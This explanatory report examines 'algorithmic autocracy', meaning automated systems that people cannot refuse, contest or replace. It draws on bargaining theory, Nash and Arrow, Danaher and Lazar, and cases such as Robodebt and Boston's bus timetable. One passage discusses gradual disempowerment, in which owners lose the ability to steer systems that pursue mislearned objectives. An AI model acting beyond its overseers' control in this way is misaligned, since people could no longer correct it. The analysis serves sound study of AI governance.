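# Algorithmic autocracy: the risk that automated decision systems override collective human bargaining

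## Bargaining, allocation and automated decisions

People settle many questions about pay, working hours, housing and public money by bargaining, in which each side makes offers and can refuse the other's. Employers, landlords and governments now also use software to settle such questions. One possible result is algorithmic autocracy, which means rule by an automated system whose decisions the people affected cannot refuse, contest or replace. The term has no settled definition, and writers with similar worries often use other words. The philosopher John Danaher, for example, uses "algocracy" to describe a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people act.

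When more nurses ask for Christmas Eve off than a hospital ward can spare, some wards have the nurses work out the rota with the head nurse, perhaps under an informal rule that whoever works Christmas gets New Year's Day off. On other wards, nurses enter their requests into a program that issues the rota. Both methods produce an allocation, a decision about who gets what. The program is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes decisions about people, or settles them in practice, with little or no human judgement in each case.

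*Experiential Benefits of Interactive Conflict Negotiation Practices in Computer-Supported Shift Planning* (Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl, 2022) describes how shift-planning programs usually handle conflicts. The program looks for a rota that satisfies every legal rule and every request. If there isn't one, it drops a less important restriction, such as a worker's request, to reach a valid rota.

Management software is common. *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (Lynn, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey of managers in six countries, 74% of whom said their firms used software for managerial tasks. That figure covers far more than rotas, and it doesn't measure how many decisions software makes on its own.

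### What bargaining does

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) defines a bargaining situation as one in which the parties have a common interest in co-operating but conflicting interests over how to do it. In its running example, Aruna would sell her house for £50,000 or more and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. Both gain from a sale at any price in between, but every extra pound for Aruna is a pound less for Mohan. If they are equally patient, they will probably agree on £60,000, which splits the £20,000 gain equally.

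The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no deal. Here, Aruna keeps her house and Mohan keeps looking. A better disagreement point usually means a stronger position, because someone who can live comfortably without a deal can hold out for better terms. Muthoo adds that a rival offer strengthens a seller's power to refuse only if she might really refuse because of it. A fixed bid of £59,000 from another buyer does nothing for Aruna, because Mohan knows she would rather take his £60,000, but a bid of £62,000 forces him to match it.

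In collective bargaining, a group negotiates together and can refuse terms together. A single nurse who refuses a Christmas shift has a poor disagreement point (the outcome if no deal is reached), because the nurse may be warned or sacked. If all the nurses on the ward refuse together, the hospital faces having nobody to staff it. Unions bargain this way over pay, and tenants or citizens can do it too. Both sides can prepare for a stand-off. Muthoo notes that a union with a large strike fund can hold out longer, and so can a firm with a full warehouse.

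Bargaining also reveals what people want. Uhde and colleagues imagine two nurses who both ask for the same Friday evening off, one to see an old friend and the other to go to a concert. If only one slot is free, a program will refuse one of them. If the nurses talk to each other, they will discover that the concert has a fixed date but the visit may not, and one phone call might solve the problem. The program lacks this information because nobody entered it, and privacy rules keep out other relevant facts altogether, such as who gets on with whom.

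In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment in which groups of three people traded coloured chips, each chip having a different private value for each player. They point out that every offer, acceptance or refusal reveals something about what the player values. Refusals also reveal information in bargaining between a firm and a union, but they are much more costly. A firm that says it can't afford to pay more may be lying, but if it endures a long strike rather than pay, the union has better reason to believe it. Muthoo suggests that opening the firm's accounts to the union could provide the same evidence at lower cost.

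Because each side has a veto, bargaining yields terms that the parties have accepted, if sometimes grudgingly. Uhde and colleagues tested whether people care about that apart from what they get. They asked 94 German-speaking healthcare workers to read four stories about scheduling conflicts and imagine themselves in them. In the version that 53 of them read, the workers first tried to resolve the conflict themselves, and the software decided only if they failed, which in effect made it their disagreement point. In the version that the other 41 read, the software decided from the start. No story revealed who got the time off. On seven-point scales, the first group rated the process an average of 4.92 for fairness, against 4.07 in the second group, and 4.60 for its effect on team spirit, against 3.76.

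The paper's abstract overstates the results by reporting benefits on all measures. Scores for mood and psychological needs did not differ overall and rose only in the story where colleagues looked for outside cover or split the shift. Participants were also reacting to a story rather than living with real rotas for a year. Still, people seem to find a process fairer when they take part in it, even if they don't know what the outcome will be.

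Bargaining has many flaws. Muthoo observes that poorer parties tend to be in more of a hurry and get worse terms as a result. One healthcare worker in the experiment said that swapping shifts is easier with some colleagues than with others. Uhde and colleagues also describe a case where a group of more than 70 nurses was supposed to fill in most of its own rota. After a while some shifts lacked proper cover, the nurses stopped taking part, and the head nurse went back to the old process. These problems make a program that simply issues a legal, fully staffed rota attractive.

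### Three ways for a machine to enter

A machine can advise a person who makes the decision. Scheduling software, for example, forecasts demand, recommends shifts and warns of rule violations, and a manager then accepts or changes the proposed rota. The manager can still listen to a nurse who objects to it.

An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions for a person or organisation, can also negotiate and sign deals for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which the AI company's models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. The agents made and refused offers themselves, and struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without asking the owners for approval. In parallel trial runs, employees represented by a weaker model got worse deals and did not notice.

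A program can also replace the negotiation and compute the outcome. It takes in requests and data and produces a rota, without anyone making an offer that someone else could turn down. The program is typically an optimiser, which searches for the option that scores highest on a stated objective and can finish without anyone's agreement.

The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) argues that entering preferences into an optimiser may do little for a worker's autonomy. For example, the system might accept preferences only about tasks when the worker cares most about shift patterns. More basically, although entering preferences can feel like bargaining, it doesn't let a worker stop the deal as a veto would, because the formula can outweigh a preference.

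These categories overlap in real workplaces. If a manager approves every proposed rota without reading it, a system meant to advise is in practice making the decisions. Managers and workers can also bypass the software. Lynn and colleagues interviewed 38 regulators, lawyers, advocates, managers and workers about scheduling in American shops and restaurants. They found that many workers and managers still arranged shifts by phone, in group chats or face to face, even where the software offered the same functions. One worker got a shift that started in two hours by asking for it in the manager's office, although about 15 people had already applied for it in the software. Bargaining had continued despite the software, but in a form that did little for the other applicants.

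### The objective function and who can read it

An optimiser scores outcomes with a formula called the objective function, which includes how much each person or group counts. Suppose a rota program adds up staffing costs, adds a penalty of €50 for every request it turns down, and picks the rota with the lowest total. Two nurses want Friday off, and giving it to both would mean booking an agency nurse for an extra €200. The program turns one of them down because the €50 penalty is lower. If the penalty were €250, it would book the agency nurse. So whoever set the penalty decided whether both nurses could have Friday off, probably months before they asked.

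According to *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023), the business priorities of the big online platforms determine these weighted goals. Social media firms, for instance, maximise "engagement" because people who scroll longer see more advertisements. Vendors sell scheduling software to employers as a way to lower labour costs. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) argues that the effects on workers depend on a system's objectives and constraints and on who builds it. It would rather give workers a say in the design than overregulate the result.

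Workers can hardly have a say over something they cannot see or understand. In a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), Danaher sets out three kinds of opacity, borrowed from the researcher Jenna Burrell:

- **Intentional:** the owner deliberately conceals how the system works.
- **Illiterate:** only people with technical training can understand it.
- **Intrinsic:** the system is too complex for even an expert to follow. This is a common problem in machine learning, where a program derives its own rules from data.

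A court can order a company to disclose secret code, and a union can hire someone to read difficult code, but neither helps much with a model that its own designers don't understand.

Opacity can also stop people from acting together. Farrell and Fourcade give the example of lenders in the United States, who once used "redlining" to mark off poor and mostly Black neighbourhoods as bad risks. Anyone who looked at a map could see it. Credit scoring then gave each borrower an individual number, and later systems drew on far weaker signals, even the average battery level of a borrower's phone. Unlike people in redlined neighbourhoods, people with low scores mostly don't know who else is affected, which makes it harder for them to organise.

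### Rule by experts and by computer

People hoped to govern by calculation long before machine learning. *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance* (Hughes, 2018) traces this hope from monarchs such as Frederick II of Prussia and Catherine the Great, who believed that the crown could advance science and reason, to the socialists and "technocrats" who wanted experts to plan the economy. In the 1960s Soviet planners adopted cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, and founded institutes to design computer control of the whole economy. Some of those institutes never got a computer, and collecting the figures for a single plan took years. In the early 1970s Salvador Allende's government in Chile set up a computer hub to co-ordinate the economy. The British cybernetician Stafford Beer advised the project and hoped that fast feedback would replace hierarchy. Economists of the Austrian school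 had long objected that no planner could match markets at pooling information about supply and demand. Hughes thinks that Walmart, which plans its huge supply chain by computer, weakens this objection. Some recent writers have proposed, half seriously, replacing democracy with an AI sovereign. Hughes prefers algorithms that are accountable to citizens, and argues that these could strengthen democracy.

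### The argument in five premises

The argument that automation could lead to algorithmic autocracy has five premises.

1. **Delegation pays.** Those who hand negotiation or allocation to a machine get better or cheaper results, so more and more of them do it.
2. **Delegation moves choices into the objective function.** Questions that people used to settle with each other become weights in a formula.
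3. **Few people control or understand that function.**
4. **The people affected lose the power to refuse.**
5. **The loss is hard to reverse.**

Premise 1 has some experimental support. In the chip-trading experiment of Zhu and colleagues, 243 people could use an AI model as an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on their own ideas, or a delegate that played for them. Only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gains. With the adviser and the coach, people altered or ignored suggestions that would have left the group better off. Yet 44% liked the adviser best and only 19% the delegate, so people do not readily delegate just because it raises gains. The experiment was a stylised game in which players made that choice themselves, whereas on a ward the hospital buys the software and the nurses have to work with it. Premise 1 requires only that delegation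 benefits whoever makes the choice.

Defenders of automation can reasonably reply to premise 2 that managers have priorities too, and that a written formula is easier to inspect and correct than a manager's habits. Hughes reports that advocates of AI rule make much the same point about human institutions in general. But the reply works only where people can read the formula and get it changed, so much depends on premise 3.

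Premise 4 does not follow from the first three. If a railway sets its timetable with an optimiser few passengers understand, that is not autocracy as long as passengers can still drive or take the bus. Similarly, nurses who can strike or move to another hospital keep their power to refuse a rota, whether a manager or software produces it. They lose that power if every hospital within reach runs similar software, or if they can no longer tell that they share a grievance.

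As for premise 5, organisations do sometimes abandon a way of allocating work, as the head nurse did when the 70 nurses stopped filling in their own rota. But the head nurse still knew how to make a rota by the old method, whereas after ten years of automatic scheduling there may be nobody on the ward who does.

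## What would make an automated system an autocracy

Political scientists mostly define autocracy by what a country lacks. In one influential study, Geddes, Wright and Frantz call a country an autocracy if it has no fair, reasonably competitive elections for policymakers. Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* explains a widely used scale on which a country is a "closed autocracy" if its citizens can choose neither the head of government nor the legislature in multi-party elections.

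Elections are a poor guide to whether software is autocratic, because nobody elects software of any kind. *Autocracy* (Anderson, Brownlee and Clarke, 2021) argues that they are a poor guide for countries too. Zambia has held ten multi-party elections since 1964, with six peaceful transfers of power, yet it is classed as an autocracy for the whole period up to 2009 in one dataset and as a democracy for some of those years in another. The paper proposes defining autocracy as "politically exclusive rule", in which a single group monopolises control of the state and other groups have no routine way to share executive power or replace the rulers. The definition does not include repression or ideology, so a mild and competent regime can still be an autocracy. A regime can also fall short of democracy without being an autocracy.

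The condition about replacement applies to software almost unchanged, but the condition about the state does not, since hospitals and landlords don't run states. However, a state monopoly matters largely because the people under it have nowhere else to go, and people within one hospital or benefits system can be similarly unable to avoid a program. It still makes sense to ignore how mild the rule is, because a rota program that gives most nurses the days they want may still be one they can neither refuse nor get rid of.

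The following three tests, which turn the working definition of algorithmic autocracy into questions, are this report's own and not an established standard.

1. Can the people affected refuse the decision, or leave, at a cost they can bear?
2. Can they find out the reasons for it and get a wrong decision reversed?
3. Can they replace the system, or change its goals, by some routine procedure?

A system is an algorithmic autocracy in the full sense only if the answer is no each time.

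A satnav is nowhere near an autocracy. It gives hardly any reasons for its route, but this matters little because the driver can ignore it or switch to another app. Residents of a side street that satnavs have filled with traffic are worse off. They never chose the app and can't turn the cars away, so they have to persuade the council to close the road to through traffic.

A welfare-fraud score is much closer to autocracy. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, and it treated dual nationality as one sign of risk. A high-risk label sent families into strict enforcement and debt collection. Case officers could in theory review each file, but according to *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), the label created a presumption of guilt that families could not overcome in practice. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts automatically and left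 welfare recipients to prove them wrong. People in both countries could hardly refuse these decisions and had little hope of reversing them, but the systems operated within democratic states. A parliamentary inquiry in the Netherlands and a Royal Commission in Australia eventually exposed what had happened, though only after the harm had built up for a long time. Benefit claimants are also a minority and can't vote a system out by themselves.

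In the third case, which is imaginary, a city council hands its budget to an optimiser and binds itself to adopt whichever split of the money scores highest. One year, this means closing a swimming pool. Residents can't refuse, short of moving away. If the council publishes the objective function, they may discover that it gives a bus journey twice the weight of a swim, but no official has the power to reopen the pool. Whether this is an autocracy therefore depends on whether residents can replace the system. They can if an ordinary council vote could repeal it before the next budget, because they could elect councillors who promise to do so. A twenty-year contract with no way out would remove that option and make the arrangement an algorithmic autocracy, even if the code were identical.

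### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher's argument is about reasons and participation. He uses "algocracy" as a neutral word, building on the sociologist A. Aneesh, who used it for a third way of organising people. Markets steer people through prices, bureaucracies through rules, and algocracies through algorithms. Danaher is worried that systems governments already use may lack the legitimacy that public decisions need to coerce people rightfully, rather than that computers will seize power for their own ends.

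The core of the argument is short:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

To support the first premise, Danaher argues that good results are not enough. Most people would reject an investigation that treated witnesses cruelly, even if it might reach more accurate verdicts. He also draws on the philosopher David Estlund's argument against "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund argued that even if some people do know best, they can't rule on that ground alone, because they owe everyone else reasons that everyone else can grasp. Danaher thinks the same argument applies to software with a better record than human officials.

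Danaher illustrates the second premise with an Amazon warehouse, where a program puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers know that the point is efficiency, but they can't find anything unless the program plots their route. Danaher fears that citizens will likewise know the purpose of the systems that make public decisions but not understand how they work. He doesn't think it would be enough to tell taxpayers that the audit software picks out likely evaders. If citizens are equals, they must be able to examine and dispute the factors it uses, though not every detail of the code. This is harder when the software is secret, uses machine learning, or has had new code added to old until hardly anyone can follow the whole.

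One response is to block or dismantle such systems. Danaher doubts that this is practical or right. Tax agencies are short of staff, and software can find evasion that their staff would miss. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automated selection also protects minorities, because it leaves less room for officials' unconscious bias. Danaher does not fully endorse this, since programmers can build bias into software too. But he thinks the possible gains are large enough that resistance would also do moral harm.

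The other response is to accommodate the systems while keeping people involved, but Danaher finds problems with every version of this. Human reviewers can't assess a system that nobody can interpret, and if only experts can interpret it, power passes to the experts. Drugs or implants wouldn't sharpen people's minds enough to handle datasets with billions of components. Citizens could record officials just as officials record them, but recordings don't explain an algorithm. People could also use AI assistants to interpret the systems that govern them. Such assistants have become far more capable since he wrote, but his objections still partly apply. Most people would depend on whoever built the assistant, and they might simply defer to it, as successful human players did in the human-computer chess teams of the time. He concludes, without much optimism, that some combination of review and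 enhancement is the most viable option.

The first premise is the weak point. Few citizens could follow how a health ministry calculates hospital budgets, with or without a computer. Danaher concedes that people already defer to experts, but regards this as a compromise they should overcome if they can. Anyone who thinks a health ministry can be legitimate as it is will want a less demanding premise, perhaps one requiring only that competent outsiders can check what the ministry does.

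### Lazar on power and publicity

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends a similar requirement in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). He starts by defining power as one-way control, in which one party can shape another's prospects, options, beliefs and desires, and the other can't do the same in return.

In the chapter *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) measures power in three ways. Its degree is how strongly it affects someone, its scope is how much of a person's life it reaches, and its concentration is how many people one party has power over. A bank's power over a borrower increases in degree if software disables the borrower's car as soon as a payment is late, where the bank once had to rely on debt collectors. Lazar's example of concentration is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. People once had to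 go through legislatures and courts to influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions. Now the chief executive of the company that owns COMPAS can do so by telling its engineers to adopt one definition of fairness rather than another.

Lazar thinks that such power can be acceptable but always needs a justification, and that good results provide only part of one. It also matters how someone uses power and whether they have a right to it. Legitimate power has limits and follows rules that people know in advance, and those subject to it can challenge decisions and ultimately replace the people in charge. The right to govern comes from the authorisation of the governed. This leads to his publicity requirement, which is that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that whoever governs them does so legitimately and with proper authority.

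Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The constable may really have been selected, but you have no way to tell, so it's hard to see why the order should give you any reason to obey. Lazar concludes that the town has tried and failed to give the constables authority.

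The publicity requirement is easier to meet than Danaher's premise in that only reasonably competent people who look into the system have to understand it. But it is also harder to meet, because those in power owe the explanation to the whole political community. A letter telling one claimant why their fraud score was high might help them appeal, but it wouldn't show anyone else whether the agency treats similar cases the same way.

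In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, a lecture on the systems that connect people online, Lazar (2024) explains why publicity is harder to secure with software than with law. Law works mostly because people choose to comply, so governments have to tell them what the law is. People can also break the law, and can do so openly to win others to their cause. Lazar calls these "accidental virtues" because they result from the way law happens to work. Software can work without telling people the rules or leaving them able to disobey. When Meta put a boundary around avatars in its virtual world, users could no longer grope each other, so Meta did not need to forbid it. Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual society whose designers have removed every option they disapprove of. Its residents do not need to know the rules, and they can resist only if the designers decide to let them.

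Lazar would object to Pre-Emptopolis even if it were pleasant, because benevolent authoritarians who follow proper procedures are still authoritarians. His real-life example is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. He finds the board's rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but its authority comes from the company's decision to create it.

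Lazar also points out that a company can change its software quickly, which counts against the idea that algorithmic power must be permanent. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, had Facebook's news feed altered to spread less polarising political material. Customs and languages shape people's lives too, but nobody is in charge of them and they take generations to change. Replacing an automated system is often technically easy, but the people affected may have no right to order it.

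### Who would be ruling?

An autocracy normally has an autocrat, and when software makes the decisions, several parties could fill that role. In the simplest case, the autocrat is the person or organisation that uses the software. A government that tracks its opponents with face recognition is still an autocrat in the ordinary sense, though the technology makes it more capable. On a smaller scale, the hospital manager who set the rota program's €50 penalty for refused requests is in charge.

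Often, though, the user can't change the settings. A judge who consults COMPAS has no say in how it defines fairness. Power then lies with the system's owners and designers. Burrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade call them the "coding elite", a loose group of software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors who often move between these roles. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) expect systems that act with less human direction to strengthen this group. Large companies produce most of the large-scale research results in machine learning, so they will probably profit most from such systems. More capable systems could also take over jobs that software could not do when the paper was written, such as setting national economic policy.

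Chan and colleagues distinguish this from a situation in which all humans lose power, including the coding elite. A society might hand a system a whole function at once, such as choosing tax policy. Or separate organisations might each delegate a little more because it benefits them, with none seeing enough risk to stop. Others call this gradual version gradual disempowerment. In either case, the owners might be unable to steer the system. It is hard to write an objective function that captures what people want, and a system that learned the right objective in training may still behave differently in a new setting. It is also hard to infer a system's long-term plan from its individual decisions. Chan and colleagues stress that none of this is inevitable, because people would be making the decisions to delegate.

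The remedy depends on who controls the system. Voters can remove a government, and a legislature can regulate a software company or break it up. If nobody is in control, people would have to regain the ability to run things themselves. A rough test is who could change the system's behaviour next week. If the hospital manager can alter the €50 penalty, the manager has the power. If only the vendor can, the vendor has it. If neither can predict what a change would do, or switch the program off without closing the ward, it is fair to say that neither is in control.

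Niu describes how power can move from officials to the software around them without anyone announcing it. The officials keep their formal authority but lose the ability to shape outcomes. Niu takes the pattern from imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to rule directly, and found that the paperwork was too much for one person. Secretaries began to attach a draft reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve or replace a draft, but replacing it meant working through the whole matter again, so the draft usually became the decision. Earlier, under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who began as messengers had gained power by choosing which reports reached the emperor first.

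Niu sees the same thing when an AI system selects the documents that an official reads and then drafts the decision. Officials who overrule the system will take the blame if they are wrong, but they can blame the system if they follow it. Niu therefore wants such systems to log what they left out as well as what they used, so that a reviewer can see whether, for instance, they regularly leave out evidence that favours a claimant.

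This complicates the replacement test. Voters may replace a minister with one who reads the same summaries and signs the same drafts. The election then changes who holds formal authority but not the source of the decisions.

Niu's statistical evidence is much weaker than the historical analogy. In ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure in a country the year after it had moved more of its public services online. A rise of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 index of online services went with a fall of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. Niu suggests that digital administrations may absorb their failures quietly. But the estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a second method that gives a significant result relies on only six countries. The index also measures online services in general rather than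 the use of AI to select documents or draft decisions. As Niu accepts, these figures don't show whether a government hides its failures or has fewer of them. The Dutch and Australian scandals are better evidence that a highly digital state can do serious harm for a long time before the public notices, though two cases can't show how common this is.

### Two objections to the word

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar argues that, roughly, a system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could have acted otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. A program that applies fixed rules doesn't meet this criterion, and the power belongs to whoever installed it. A system that has learned its own rules, and works too fast and on too large a scale for its owners to control, may meet it. The criterion doesn't mention will or consciousness, though some people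 will say that a machine can't be an autocrat without a will. Lazar opens the paper with a reply from the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in the 1920s that a tool can become a master "not because it has a will but because man has not".

Lazar thinks that chatbots already pass this test. Anthropic's first "constitution" for its model Claude mixed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with others from Apple's terms of service, and did not rank them, so the model itself decided much of what users could and couldn't do with it. This seems right, but the power is modest, because users can go to another chatbot and the company can retrain the model. The objection is therefore sound for much of today's software, where some human could still change the outcome and is better called an "autocrat" than the program is. But nurses who can't refuse, contest or replace a rota are in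 the same position whether or not anything in the system has a will.

A more serious objection is that talk of algorithmic rule hides the humans who are responsible. Chan and colleagues discuss critics who call AI agency a myth that mystifies the technology and conceals both the decisions of its makers and the often exploited workers behind it. Chan and colleagues agree that responsibility stays with humans, but they don't think it follows that software can't be an agent in any sense. They use "agent" in a limited sense, for a system that pursues a goal over time, acts on the world directly, and works out the method for itself. An employee is also an agent, and an employer can still be liable for hiring one negligently. Chan and colleagues argue that people who insist software can never be an agent won't notice when they are handing their own agency over to it.

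That reply works only if people who use the word go on to name the humans involved, and it isn't always obvious who they are. Niu borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish. It describes a human operator who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. A case officer who signs off a fraud score is an example. The people who chose the system and set its goals would escape blame whether it fell on the officer or on "the algorithm".

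## How an optimising system removes the need for agreement

Economists use one kind of mathematics for deals that two sides must both accept, and another for picking the best outcome on everyone's behalf. The two methods can divide the same goods very differently. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash studied deals between two people who could gain by co-operating in more than one way. He assumed that neither could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. His examples included trade between two countries and talks between an employer and a union.

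Nash asked what each of two bargainers should expect to get. He measured outcomes in utility, a number that is higher the more a person likes the outcome. He assumed that both people were highly rational, equally good at bargaining and fully aware of each other's tastes. He then set some conditions for a reasonable solution. The two would never settle for one deal if another would make both of them better off. If their positions were identical, they would gain equally. If they would choose a deal from a long list, they would also choose it from any shorter list that still included it. Finally, the scale of the numbers shouldn't matter, because doubling all of one person's utilities doesn't change that person's preferences.

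Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions. It picks the deal with the largest product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point, which is what each person gets without a deal. If either person gains nothing, the product is zero, so the rule avoids deals that give one side all the benefit.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without using money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, but Jack gets it because the deal has to be worth his while too. Someone maximising the total gain would leave the ball with Bill, which would raise the total from 17 to 18 but reduce Jack's gain to 4 and the product to 56.

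### Dividing 100 units

Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide, of which A gets x. A's utility is x. B gets twice as much utility from each unit, so B's is 2(100 − x). If they can't agree, each ends up with a utility of 20. A will therefore refuse anything below 20 units, and B will refuse anything below 10. Nash's rule maximises

(x − 20) × (180 − 2x),

where the first bracket is A's gain and the second is B's. The product is largest at x = 55, halfway between the 20 units that A insists on and the 90 that B would let A have.

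The other kind of mathematics uses a social welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome by combining everyone's utility. A common version is the weighted sum, which multiplies each person's utility by a weight and adds up the results. The economist John Harsanyi defended this version in 1955 by proving that if individuals and society all choose consistently when outcomes are uncertain, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

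With equal weights, the sum in this example is x + 2(100 − x), or 200 − x. That is largest when x is zero, so B gets all 100 units. In a negotiation, A would veto this split, because A can get a utility of 20 by walking away. But the formula has no term for that option, and an optimiser can finish its search without consulting A.

A designer might fix this by requiring that A get at least 20. The optimiser then gives A exactly 20 units and B the other 80. A is only as well off as with no deal, while B gains 140. A guarantee that nobody will lose can therefore leave one side with none of the benefit.

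The designer could also raise A's weight. A still gets nothing if the weight is below 2, but gets all 100 units if it is above 2, leaving B with none. As with the rota program's €50 penalty, whoever sets the number decides the outcome, and here a small change in the weight can reverse it.

The jumps are this extreme only because the utilities are linear, meaning that the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first. People usually value an extra unit less when they already have a lot. If A's utility is 10√x and B's is 20√(100 − x), the shares change smoothly:

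| Weight on A (B's weight is 1) | A's units, linear utilities | A's units, curved utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 47 |
| 2.1 | 100 | 52 |
| 4 | 100 | 80 |

With the curved utilities and equal weights, A would accept the optimiser's offer, because 20 units now give A a utility of about 45. So a weighted sum doesn't always produce an outcome a party would veto. But A still gets much less than it would from bargaining, since Nash's rule gives it about 54 units.

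Bargaining isn't always better for the weaker side, though. If A's disagreement payoff in the linear example falls from 20 to 0, perhaps because the only other employer in town has closed, A's bargained share falls from 55 units to 45. The weighted sum doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on A's alternatives. Someone who wants to protect people with poor alternatives could reasonably prefer a sum that gives those people a generous weight. But those people would then depend on whoever sets the weight to keep it generous.

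Nash's solution also includes an implicit weight. His proof rescales the two utilities so that the bargained deal also gives the largest plain sum. In the linear example, this amounts to giving A a weight of 2. With that weight, every split has the same sum, so maximising the sum alone couldn't have found 55. Nash's weight follows from what the two sides want and what they could get elsewhere, whereas in an optimiser someone sets the weight directly.

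### Could a machine compute the bargain?

A designer could just as easily have the program maximise Nash's product instead of a sum, which would give A 55 units without any meeting. Some people might fare better this way than in real negotiations, where negotiators run out of patience or misjudge each other.

But someone has to tell the program what each side's disagreement point is. If A claims that A would get 40 without a deal, A's share rises to 65. If A's employer enters 0 for A instead, A's share falls to 45. Negotiators can test such claims by refusing a deal, as a union does when it strikes, but a program that settles the matter at once never tests them. The program also needs everyone's utilities, which Nash assumed the two sides knew.

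Even an accurate disagreement point constrains nobody once refusal is impossible. In Nash's model, B accepts a deal that gives A 55 units because A could otherwise leave and get 20. If the program's decision applies to A regardless, A no longer has that option. The operator could lower the 20 next year, or have the program maximise a sum instead of the product, and A would have no way to object that would hurt the operator. A might still get 55 units for years, but only as long as the operator chooses to allow it.

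### Arrow's dictator

A weight above 2 gives A everything, but neither A nor whoever set the weight is a dictator in the technical sense that the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the word in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951).

Arrow studied how to turn several people's rankings into one ranking for the group. Majority voting sometimes can't do this. Suppose three nurses are choosing between an early, a late and a split rota. The first ranks them early, late, split; the second late, split, early; and the third split, early, late. Two of the three prefer early to late, two prefer late to split, and two prefer split to early, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

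Arrow looked for a rule that always gives a consistent ranking, respects any preference that everyone shares, and compares two options only by how people rank those two. He proved that with three or more options, every such rule has what he called a dictator, one person whose preference between any two options becomes the group's, whatever the others want.

Arrow's dictator needs no power in the ordinary sense. If a bug made a rota program always follow one junior nurse's ranking, that nurse would be the dictator, perhaps without knowing it, and still couldn't give anyone an order. A political dictator gives orders and can punish those who disobey, but may not care when a village holds its harvest festival. Leaving even that one decision to the villagers is enough to fail Arrow's definition.

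In the example, A isn't Arrow's dictator even with a weight of 3, because the program would favour B if each unit were worth 5 to B instead of 2. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the weighted sum, because the sum uses people's rankings and also compares how much each person gains. Preferences alone don't settle how much of A's utility is worth one point of B's, so somebody has to choose. That person may receive none of the 100 units and appear nowhere in the formula, so anyone looking for Arrow's dictator would miss them.

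### A simulated tax planner

*The AI Economist*, published in 2020 by Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce, was an early attempt to have a machine learn policy from an objective. In its simulation, workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses to earn coins. A planner set the tax rate for each income bracket and shared the revenue equally among the workers. They all learned by trial and error, the workers to do well for themselves and the planner to maximise equality multiplied by productivity.

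Measured by equality multiplied by productivity, the planner's taxes did 16% better than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Some workers learned to lower their average tax by alternating between high and low incomes. The planner had to anticipate such reactions, but it didn't need the workers' consent, and they couldn't vote on the taxes or leave. The researchers also chose the objective for them, whereas the later Democratic AI project trained a system on players' votes. The objective looks a little like Nash's rule, but it includes no disagreement points, so a tax that left one worker worse off than no tax could still score highest.

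### Boston's new school timetable

Late in 2017, Boston tried to introduce an optimised school timetable, and the affected families could still fight it. The district wanted teenagers to start later because research links more sleep to better health and results. But one bus can serve several schools only if they start at different times, so if high schools start later, other schools must start earlier or the city must pay for more buses. Ito writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the district had wanted to change its start times for decades, but the cost of each possible timetable was too hard to calculate.

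In 2017 the district held a contest, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won it: the professor Dimitris Bertsimas and two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin. *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes*, published in 2019, describes their method. They first built a routing program to work out how many buses a given timetable needs, then used a simpler estimate of that cost to search for good timetables. They couldn't score schools one at a time, because the cost of one school's start time depends on when nearby schools start.

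Besides saving money, the district wanted high schools to start after 8 a.m., young children to get home before dark, the most medically fragile pupils to have priority, and start times to be spread more fairly between racial groups. In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the law professor Ellen Goodman puts the possible saving at up to $15 million a year. Officials said there were 1.8 octodecillion possible timetables, roughly the number of ways to give 120 schools one of three start times each.

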